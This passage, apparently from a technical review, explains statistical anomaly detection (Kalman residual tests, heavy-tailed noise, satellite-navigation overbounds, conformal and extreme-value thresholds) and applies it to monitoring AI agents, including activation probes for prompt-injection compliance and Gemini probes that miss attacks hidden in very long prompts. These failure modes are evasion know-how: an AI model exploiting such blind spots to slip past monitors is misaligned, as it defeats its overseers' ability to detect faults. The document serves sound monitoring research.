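In the example, q is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. If the model holds, q follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 on 5% of normal calls and 9 on 0.27%. With m sensors, q becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residual vector from zero, and its chi-squared distribution has m degrees of freedom.

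This test is useful partly because it needs no ground truth. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a similar test on the error of the filter's estimate. That test requires the true state, so it works only in simulation or alongside a separate validation system.

To catch smaller faults, a monitor can add up q over a window of n steps. As *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) explains, the sum then follows a chi-squared distribution with n × m degrees of freedom, so the average of q/m should be close to 1. An average above 1 may mean that the errors are more variable than the filter assumes or that the estimates have a significant bias (*Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation*, 2021), and the operator can't tell which from the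 average alone.

The average is also misleading if large residuals have already been removed. Tracking systems often discard readings that fall too far from the prediction, which is called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual comparison is no longer valid for the readings that pass. With one sensor and a gate that removes the largest 5% of Gaussian residuals, the average for the rest should be 0.76, not 1. If the true standard deviation were 45% larger than the filter assumed, the average after the same gate would be about 1.0, and the filter would wrongly appear correct. Deleting flagged agent runs from the log before checking the average can hide errors in the same way.

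### What a constant bias does

Let z = r/√S be the standardised residual, and suppose a bias moves its mean from 0 to δ = 0.3 while its variance stays at 1. One way to look for the bias is to average n values of z, keeping their signs. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the bias moves its mean by δ. The shift equals three standard deviations when

δ = 3/√n, so n = 9/δ² = 9/0.09 = 100

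The windowed chi-squared test averages z² instead. Without a bias, z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average of n squares has a standard deviation of √(2/n). With the bias, the mean of z² is 1 + δ², a rise of only 0.09. That rise equals three standard deviations when

δ² = 3√(2/n), so n = 18/δ⁴ = 18/0.0081 ≈ 2,200

The difference arises because squaring discards the sign. Adding 0.3 to residuals of +1 and −1 raises their average from 0 to 0.3. Their squares become 1.69 and 0.49, so the decrease in one offsets most of the increase in the other, and the average square rises only from 1 to 1.09.

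| Offset, in standard deviations | Observations needed, signed average | Observations needed, average square |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 180,000 |

With these numbers, the expected value of the statistic equals a three-sigma threshold, so the monitor would detect the bias only about half the time. To detect an offset of 0.3 in 90% of windows, the signed average needs about 200 observations per window and the average square needs about 4,800.

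The squared test is still worth running because if the noise doubled in standard deviation without any bias, the average square would rise from 1 to 4, while the signed average would stay near zero. Both tests take very little computation, and a monitor can use both if it divides its false-alarm budget between them. With a running sum of signed residuals, the monitor also doesn't need to choose the window in advance.

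Both calculations assume that the bias stays in the residual, but a Kalman filter often absorbs it into its estimate. Suppose the clock in the latency example starts adding 0.15 seconds to every call, or 0.3 standard deviations of the residual. The first residual is 0.15 seconds too high on average. The filter then moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the biased reading, so the next residual is 0.12 seconds too high, the one after that 0.096, and so on. These shifts add up to 0.75 seconds, which raises the average residual over 100 calls by 0.0075 seconds, compared with noise of 0.05 seconds in that average. Neither test is likely to detect the bias, and waiting longer doesn't help, because the estimate already includes nearly all of it.

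A steady trend does leave a constant offset. If the underlying call time rises by 0.03 seconds per call, the prediction lags by 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 seconds, which is the offset in the table. The signed average reaches its threshold after roughly 100 calls, when calls have slowed by 3 seconds, and the average square reaches its threshold after about 2,200, when they have slowed by more than a minute. A monitor that kept predicting 2.0 seconds would have detected the slowdown much sooner. Letting the prediction adapt reduces false alarms from harmless changes in load, but it also hides slow faults.

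### When the noise is not Gaussian

Heavy-tailed noise makes extreme residuals more common and also makes a filter's predictions worse. Konakov and Mozgunov (2015), in *Limits of Kalman Filter application in heavy tailed problems*, simulated a hidden quantity whose step-to-step changes followed an alpha-stable distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian at α = 2 and has heavier tails as α falls. The filter's average squared error was 20% higher than in the Gaussian case at α = 1.85 and six times as high at α = 1.5. The changes have infinite variance for any α below 2, so the exact ratios depend on which extreme values occurred in the simulations, but the error clearly grows as the tails get heavier.

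Konakov and Mozgunov suggest that the filter underestimates how much the hidden quantity can change, and so gives new readings too little weight to keep up when that quantity jumps. In the latency example, a single jump of 5 seconds would leave average residuals of 5.0, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.6 seconds over the next six calls. All six exceed a limit of 1.5 seconds, so one harmless move to a slower server would produce about six alarms.

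In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) simulated a control system with two outputs and a chi-squared detector designed to flag 5% of normal steps. The false alarm rate was 5% under Gaussian noise but 29.81% when the noise followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

The heavy tail can explain only a small part of that increase. If a two-dimensional Student-t residual has exactly the covariance that the detector assumes, it exceeds the 5% threshold about 6% of the time. The paper describes the two kinds of noise as having the same covariance, but the simulated Student-t noise probably had a larger one. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of assuming too small a variance than about the effect of a heavy tail at a 5% threshold. The earlier Student-t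 calculations also showed that a heavy tail does little harm at that threshold.

Their remedy extends Chebyshev's inequality to several outputs. With p outputs, q exceeds a value a with probability at most p/a for any noise that has the assumed covariance. Setting p/a = 5% with p = 2 gives a threshold of 40, compared with 5.99 for the Gaussian rule. This detector flagged none of the steps with Gaussian noise and 0.83% of those with Student-t noise. However, the higher threshold makes faults much harder to detect. With Gaussian noise, a fault that shifts the residual by four standard deviations would raise an alarm about 95% of the time at a threshold of 5.99 and about 1% of the time at 40.

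An operator with recorded residuals can usually do better than this. *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (2020) sets a threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate for every distribution within a certain distance of the recorded one. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* estimates moments from the recorded residuals when no physical model is available, but warns that sampling error then affects the false-alarm rate.

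#### Recomputing the residual's distribution

If the operator knows the distribution of the noise, it is better to calculate the residual's distribution exactly. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* does this for noise that is a mixture of Gaussians. A residual contains the current measurement noise plus diminishing contributions from the noise at earlier steps. In the paper's example, each noise value comes from one of six Gaussians, so ten steps give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Each combination gives a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. Most of these Gaussians are nearly identical, and merging them left 282.

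At a threshold of 0.75, this mixture predicted a false-alarm rate of 47.8% per step, close to the 48.4% found in simulation. The ordinary chi-squared distribution would have predicted 38.6%. However, a threshold that flags nearly half of all normal readings lies in the middle of the distribution, where fitting is easy. Far enough out, a mixture of Gaussians has the thin tail of its widest component, so a mixture that fits most of the data can still underestimate how often very large residuals occur.

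#### Filters for unknown noise

Another approach changes the filter instead of the threshold. The Kalman filter minimises the average squared error for noise with known variances. The H-infinity filter limits the ratio of the estimation error to the total size of the disturbances, whatever form they take. A parameter α (unrelated to the α of the alpha-stable family) controls how conservative the filter is, and α = 0 gives the Kalman filter.

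The H-infinity filter gives new readings more weight. In the latency example, α = 2.5 raises the long-run gain from 0.20 to 0.29. The filter recovers from jumps sooner, but it follows a slow fault more closely, so a trend of 0.03 seconds per call leaves an offset of 0.10 seconds instead of 0.15.

Zhang, Nie and Yin (2025), in *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise*, compared the H-infinity and Kalman filters on a simulated system with a sudden fault at step 201. The fault stood out in the H-infinity filter's residuals, while a smaller version of it was nearly invisible in the Kalman filter's. They show this in plots and report no false-alarm or detection rates. The noise in their example is a running sum of Gaussian errors, so it accumulates over time but is Gaussian at every step, not heavy-tailed. The Kalman filter failed because it assumed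 the noise was independent from step to step. An engineer who knew that the noise accumulated could add it to the Kalman filter as another hidden quantity to estimate.

### Overbounds in satellite navigation

Engineers who build aircraft navigation systems must account for heavy-tailed errors, because a missed fault can put an aircraft in the wrong place with no warning to the pilot. A satellite receiver measures its distance to each visible satellite and solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With five or more satellites, it has more measurements than it needs, so it can leave out one satellite, compute its position from the others and predict the distance to the omitted satellite.

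In *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2025) base a test on this residual, which they call the jackknife residual. It is a weighted sum of the errors in the individual distances, so they can compute its distribution numerically if the errors are independent and average zero, whatever the shape of their distributions. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for each set of n measurements, they test each satellite at 5%/n. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) extends the approach to simultaneous faults.

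The test still needs a distribution for the errors in normal operation. Satellite systems have little bandwidth for sending receivers a detailed one, so engineers use an overbound, a simple distribution chosen so that it never understates large errors. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the standard definition for errors that are symmetric around zero with a single peak. If F_e(x) is the probability that the true error is below x, and F_ob(x) is the same probability under the overbound, then

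F_ob(x) ≥ F_e(x) below the median, and F_ob(x) ≤ F_e(x) above it

The overbound therefore has at least as much probability beyond any given distance from the centre as the true distribution. For symmetric distributions with a single peak, this still holds when errors are added together, so overbounds for the errors in each measured distance also give an overbound for the error in the calculated position.

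A Gaussian can overbound heavy-tailed data only if its standard deviation is very large. For example, a Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 2.8 to bound a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, out to ten standard deviations. Based on that Gaussian, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.6, although 1.8 would be enough, and the true false-alarm rate is 0.24%. The overbound is safe in the tail, but it makes the detector far less sensitive than its designer intended.

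Yan and colleagues measured this loss by comparing a Gaussian overbound with one built from two Gaussians, a narrow one for the core and a wide one for the tail. They simulated heavy-tailed errors at 648 locations around the world, every five minutes for a day, and added 10 metres to one randomly chosen distance each time. Both overbounds were designed for a 5% false-alarm rate. The two-part overbound gave detection rates above 95% at most locations, while the Gaussian overbound gave a rate of only 85% at nearly half of them.

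They also tested both detectors on a real fault. On 28 January 2023, the clock of a GPS satellite began to go wrong at 15:02:30. The detector with the two-part overbound raised an alarm at 15:03:00, the next reading in the data. The detector with the Gaussian overbound first raised an alarm at 15:12:00 and missed the fault for most of its duration. The two-part detector also missed the fault for most of an hour later, which Yan and colleagues attribute to building the error model from only one month of data. This is one fault at one receiving station, but the difference agrees with the simulations.

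Their method assumes that normal errors have no bias, but Li and colleagues describe how overbounds can allow for one. A paired overbound uses two Gaussians, one shifted to the left and one to the right, so that the true distribution lies between them everywhere. This also covers lopsided errors, but the shifts and widths can become large. Li and colleagues tighten the bound by using a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak, for the core and a Gaussian for the tails. They measure the gain by the vertical protection level, a limit that the error in altitude should exceed only with a tiny stated probability. The new bound cut the average level by 15% for symmetric errors, compared with a single Gaussian, and by 47% for biased, lopsided errors, compared with an established version of the paired Gaussian.

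### When the monitor has to learn the prediction

The satellite receiver gets its prediction from geometry. No equation gives the number of tokens an agent should use or the grade a judge should award, so a monitor for a language model has to learn its predictions from past cases. If x stands for what the monitor knows about a case, f(x) for the true average of such cases and g(x) for the learned prediction, the residual is

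y − g(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]

The first bracket is the ordinary variation between similar cases. The second is the predictor's error, which acts as a bias because it is the same for every case of the same kind. A test that is good at detecting small biases will therefore also detect the predictor's error. Suppose this error varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 0.3, measured in units of the ordinary variation. A test that takes the signed average over a batch of 100 healthy runs of one kind of task, with a threshold at three standard deviations, would give a false alarm for 0.27% of batches if the predictor had no error, but with this error it gives one for 34%.

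Ouyang and colleagues trained a predictor on recorded runs to forecast token use, not to detect faults. It gave a 90% interval for the total token use of each new run. The intervals issued before a run began contained only 82.0% of the outcomes, even though they had widened the intervals using separate calibration tasks. A monitor that raised an alarm for every run outside its interval would therefore flag 18% of these runs instead of 10%. Intervals based on the agent's own forecast contained just 52.7% of the outcomes.

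Ouyang and colleagues also tested the predictor on kinds of task absent from its training data. Its error during a run was 47% larger than that of the agent's own forecasts. After the predictor had seen 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller. An operator who gives an agent a new kind of work can therefore expect a burst of false alarms until the monitor has seen some examples. As with any reference data, the training runs need to be mostly healthy, or the predictor needs to be fitted with robust estimators.

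Updating the forecast during the run made it much more accurate, and coverage rose to 91.2%. But an updated forecast can hide a fault from a monitor, as the Kalman filter does when it follows a biased clock. The number of calls without progress was one of the most important inputs to the updated forecast. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the wasted calls raise the forecast, and the final total may look close to it. A forecast made before the run is less accurate, but the fault can't affect it. It is safer to test the final total against that first forecast as well, or to leave out inputs that a fault would change.

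Leaving one measurement out is easier to apply to AI monitoring because it needs no physical model. An operator with several judges could predict each judge's grade from the others' and test the difference, which would expose one judge whose bias had changed. This works in satellite navigation because a faulty clock on one satellite doesn't affect the rest. But judges built on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake, and their residuals would then stay small.

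## Setting thresholds from calibration data

A robust estimate or a good prediction can improve an anomaly score, but the operator still has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A Gaussian formula for this threshold can be badly wrong in the tails. The operator can instead run the monitor on calibration data, which are normal cases not used to fit it, and set the threshold from the resulting scores.

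### The rank rule and the conformal p-value

The operator sets the threshold T_r to the r-th largest of m calibration scores. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is higher than T_r.

If nothing distinguishes a new normal case from the m calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds T_r only if it takes one of the top r places, so the false-alarm rate averages r/(m + 1), or less if some scores are tied. With 99 calibration cases and r = 5, the average is 5%. This result depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for Gaussian, heavy-tailed, skewed and multi-peaked scores.

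The method does need exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but cases from a drifting system are not, because the newest one tends to differ from the rest. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies the method to computer-generated designs, adds the condition that the score must be trained independently of the calibration data. Otherwise the calibration scores may be too low, as happens when a Mahalanobis monitor scores the same inputs used to estimate its covariance matrix.

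The same rule is often written as a conformal p-value. For a new score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s)/(m + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as s, then p = 4/100 = 0.04. Raising an alarm whenever p is at most α keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below α. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new case. Without it, a score higher than every calibration score would have a p-value of zero, which a finite sample can't justify.

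P-values put different scores on one scale, and a monitor can also accumulate them as evidence over time. *GridAnchor* (2026), a checker for AI agents that manage energy systems, computes p-values separately for six kinds of claim because the scores are distributed differently for each kind. This avoids pooling database lookups with web searches, but each kind then needs enough calibration cases of its own.

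Coarse scores limit which false-alarm rates an operator can choose. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which tests conformal thresholds on language-model classifiers, points out that tied scores stay tied after the conversion. With the judge that gave 5% of harmless cases a 3, 2% a 4 and 1% a 5, the operator can have a false-alarm rate of 3% or 8%, but nothing in between. The conversion also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it can't help a monitor that gives anomalous cases low scores.

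### How many calibration cases a threshold needs

The rate r/(m + 1) is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so the threshold from any one set may have a higher or lower true rate. With 99 cases and r = 5, the true rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 5% for about 45% of calibration sets.

An operator who wants more certainty can use a smaller r. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Let t* be the score that normal cases exceed with probability α. The threshold T_r is too low only if it lies below t*, which happens when fewer than r calibration scores exceed t*. If the cases are independent, the number that exceed t* follows a binomial distribution, so the operator can use any r for which

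Pr(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ

The strictest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest calibration score. It fails only if all m scores are at or below t*, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Setting (1 − α)^m ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

m ≥ log δ/log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases.

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Calibration cases needed, average guarantee | Calibration cases needed, 95% confidence |
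|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | about 300,000 |

95% confidence requires about three times as many cases as the average guarantee. It also requires independent cases, as Gao notes, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones.

A threshold set from the minimum number of calibration cases is much stricter than the operator asked for. With 59 cases and r = 1, the false-alarm rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, when 5% would have been acceptable, and the higher threshold reduces detections. With 1,000 cases, the operator can use the 39th largest score, and the rate averages 3.9%. A larger sample also protects against contamination. If one of the 59 "normal" cases is really an attack, its score may become the threshold. Among 1,000 cases, one such mistake moves the threshold by only one rank.

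*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a different bound for a safety detector. If a share q of the m calibration scores lies above the threshold, then with confidence 1 − δ the false-alarm rate is at most

q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m))

The bound comes from an inequality that holds for every threshold at once, so the operator can look at the scores before choosing one. But this freedom requires much more data. At 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds 5% until m reaches 738.

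#### Controlling the share of alarms that are false

An operator who reviews cases in batches can directly limit the share of alarms that are false, which a low false-alarm rate doesn't do. *GridAnchor* uses a standard procedure that aims to keep the expected share at or below a target q. The procedure sorts the k p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i/k, and flags the i cases with the lowest p-values.

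The p-values in a batch all depend on the same calibration scores, so they are not independent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that the procedure still controls the share of alarms that are false, on average over calibration sets. They also gave a version whose guarantee applies to the particular calibration set in use.

The procedure can need a lot of calibration data. For a batch of 10,000 tasks and q = 10%, flagging one task on its own requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less, which takes at least 99,999 calibration cases. If twenty tasks stand out together, p-values of 0.0002 are low enough, and 4,999 calibration cases are enough to produce them.

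### Counting tasks instead of steps

These formulas apply to whatever the operator counts as a case. As in the earlier example, a 5% false alarm rate per step becomes 40% per task over ten independent steps, and 64% over twenty. If the steps are dependent, the rate per ten-step task can be anything from 5%, when the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, when no task has more than one.

If the operator ranks tasks instead of steps, they don't need to know how the steps within a task depend on one another. The operator records the highest score in each calibration task, sorts these maxima and uses T_r as the threshold at every step. A task then has at least one alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds T_r, so the bound applies per task whatever the dependence between steps.

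Ranking task maxima takes hardly any more data than applying the formula to individual steps. For a 5% rate per task with ten independent steps, the rate per step would have to be 0.51%, and the formula would require 585 calibration steps. Ranking maxima requires 59 tasks, or 590 steps.

The calibration tasks must be similar in length to the new ones. If a threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% per task when tasks have ten independent steps, the rate rises to 9.75% when they have twenty, even though each step is as normal as before.

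### An audit of activation monitors

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, applied the rank rule with 95% confidence to monitors in four settings. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used activations, one that used only visible information (mostly text), and a joint monitor that used both. The table gives the results for the joint monitors, with the measured false-alarm rate in brackets.

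| What the monitor predicts | Normal calibration cases | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% budget | Detection rate, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
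| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the high-stakes setting, the small calibration set made the threshold stricter than the 5% budget required. With 69 cases, only the highest score qualified as a threshold, and the monitor raised false alarms on just 0.7% of normal prompts. The strict threshold therefore explains some of the gap between the AUROC of 0.957 and the detection rate of 64%.

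In the refusal setting, the calibration set was larger and better data would have helped less. When Gao set the activation monitor's threshold to aim at 5% without the extra confidence margin, detection rose only from 72% to 75%. The scores of the remaining refusals overlapped with those of ordinary requests. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that had not, the joint monitor still detected 71% at the 5% budget.

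On AgentDojo, the calibration cases didn't represent the test cases, and all three monitors exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget. The rule allowed a threshold at the fifth-largest of 100 calibration scores, which gave 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. On the test set, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%, and each of the other two monitors did so in 15, or 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a monitor would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms.

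Gao doesn't identify the cause, but the cases may have been less independent than the formula assumes. Each combined a user's task with an injected instruction, and no user task appeared in both sets. Cases that shared a user task may have had similar scores, so 100 cases could contain much less information than 100 independent ones.

The earlier example, in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 unsafe cases, also came from AgentDojo. Counting each set of ten attempts as one case greatly affected the results. When Gao recalibrated the visible-information monitor for single attempts, its detection rate at the 5% budget was 36%, compared with 5% for sets of ten. The 36% figure is based on only 14 unsafe cases.

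False alarms can also fall unevenly across users. At the 5% budget, the visible-information monitor's overall false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was 2.7%, but both false alarms came from tasks in the Slack messaging application, where the rate was 14.3%.

The web-agent setting had only 23 calibration cases. The formula requires 59 for one budget and 29 for the other, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor with no threshold never raises an alarm, and reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have made the monitor look successful.

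The audit is small. Gao had decided in advance that the AgentDojo test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, but it had 38, and the web-agent test fell one case short of a similar minimum. Both tests used one layer of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and AgentDojo covered one kind of attack. For the other two settings, Gao had seen results on the same benchmarks before running the analysis. The four settings are not a random sample, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail.

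### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests are a larger example of monitors whose calibration data differ from later cases. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data, instead of using the rank rule. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The researchers therefore treated false alarms on ordinary traffic as much worse than the other errors, but set no upper limit on their rate.

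The validation data contained only short prompts. The test data also included prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by adding large amounts of code to ordinary coding questions.

| Probe | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
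| Sum of 20 maxima over tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest average over 10-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The way each probe combines its token scores explains the two worst results. In an average over 900,000 tokens, a 1,000-token attack has a weight of about 0.1%, so it barely moves the score. A maximum gives more false alarms on longer prompts because every extra token is another chance for a high score. If token scores were independent and a probe using the maximum gave a false alarm on 1% of 1,000-token prompts, it would give one on more than 99.9% of 900,000-token prompts. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower.

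The rank rule would not have prevented this, because a threshold set on short prompts has a guarantee only for short prompts. If the mix of inputs changes, an operator can sometimes give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common, but this cannot help if the calibration set contains no long prompts.

For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that scores ten-token windows. It handled long prompts without training on them, whereas training the attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They also tried two thresholds, using the probe alone to classify prompts with very low or very high scores and passing those in between to a larger language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

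### Extending the tail beyond the data

The rank rule can't support a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 calibration scores. Developers have the same difficulty when they estimate rare behaviours. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulations lose precision once a behaviour is rare enough.

Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which scores exceed a high cut-off u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) apply extreme value theory to distances inside image classifiers. For each class, they measure how far each training picture's features lie from those of its neighbours in the same class, then fit the tail to the largest distances.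 The classifier gives no answer when a new picture lies too far out.

The distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. For y above zero,

Pr(S − u > y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0

Pr(S − u > y, given S > u) ≈ e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0

A negative shape ξ means scores have a maximum possible value. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, which Gaussian scores approach at very high cut-offs. A positive shape gives a heavy tail that falls as a power of the score. For example, a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3.

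Let ζ be the share of calibration scores above u. To find the threshold t for a false-alarm rate α, multiply the formula by ζ, set the result equal to α and solve for t:

t = u + (σ/ξ)[(ζ/α)^ξ − 1] if ξ ≠ 0

t = u + σ log(ζ/α) if ξ = 0

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scores are above u = 2, so ζ = 0.02, and the fitted scale is 0.5. For a rate α of 1 in 100,000, ζ/α is 2,000. If ξ = 0, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 7.60 = 5.8. If ξ = 0.3, then 2,000^0.3 = 9.78, and the threshold is 2 + (0.5/0.3) × 8.78 = 16.6.

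| Shape | Threshold for 1 in 1,000 | Threshold for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.15 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 16.6 |

About ten of the 10,000 scores lie above the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, so the data constrain that threshold to a narrow range. The threshold for 1 in 100,000 depends almost entirely on the shape parameter, which 200 scores determine poorly. The usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so an estimate of 0.15 is compatible with both 0 and 0.3. If the true shape parameter were 0.3, a threshold of 5.8 would produce about 38 false alarms per 100,000 cases instead of one.

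Lowering the cut-off would give more scores to fit, but the extra scores would come from nearer the middle of the distribution, where the theorem may not apply. The fit also can't account for kinds of task that are missing from the calibration data. If 1 task in 50,000 is of a harmless kind that always scores 20, a calibration set of 10,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Those tasks alone would then produce two false alarms per 100,000 tasks, even at the threshold of 16.6.

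Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared target and actual false-alarm rates on seven public datasets, using scores from a mixture of Gaussians. For a target of 1%, the actual rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% on the five datasets with 16 or fewer variables, but 1.8% on the dataset with 36 variables and 4.1% on the one with 64. For a target of 0.1%, the actual rate was between 0.01% and 0.16% on the same five datasets, and 0.4% and 1.2% on the other two.

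Asadi attributes the excess to the difficulty of fitting the mixture in many dimensions. The thresholds also came from training-data scores, which tend to be too low, so separate calibration data would probably have removed some of the error. Asadi did not test targets below the reciprocal of the sample size, where an operator would most need the extrapolation.

### Forecasting rare model behaviours

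Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested a similar extrapolation at Anthropic. They wanted to predict from a small set of test queries how a model would behave across a much larger number. Their basic quantity is a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries.
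2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest p among n queries.

A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method assumes that ψ has a shape parameter of zero instead of estimating it. Each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the top 1 in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the method forecasts p = 10⁻² for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top 1 in 100,000. A behaviour that almost never appeared in testing would be likely to appear if a user sent the worst of those 100,000 queries several times.

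In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings and four models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large.

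They compared this with fitting a Gaussian to all the ψ scores and extrapolating from its mean and standard deviation, much as a three-sigma threshold does. The Gaussian's average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. The tail method's average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, while the Gaussian's was between 3.3 and 4.0, meaning its forecasts were typically off by a factor of thousands.

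The tail method also did better when the researchers forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. But the two methods had similar errors when the researchers averaged or otherwise combined the answers to sets of ten questions and forecast the highest result.

Fitting a line to ten points makes each forecast depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, far short of the billions of queries that a public model receives. Test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments did not test whether the forecasts hold when users start asking different things. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the forecasts more accurate by fine-tuning the model so that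 the same method predicts its tail risk better.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have required many responses per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the broader probability by sampling from a model whose activations they had altered to make harmful answers more common. They weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

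They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close to the observed values. But F came directly from the test queries, with no fitted tail, so the formula predicts zero chance of exceeding the highest risk already seen. The experiment supports estimates within the range of the data but doesn't test extrapolation beyond it. The queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so a random split would put versions of the same question on both sides and make prediction easier.

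These risks are sensitive to the exact wording of a query. One question had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, and a rewording with nearly the same meaning had a 19% chance. If users start to phrase the same requests differently, the tail can therefore change, and a forecast from the old queries would no longer apply.

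## Errors that accumulate, and detectors that add up small deviations

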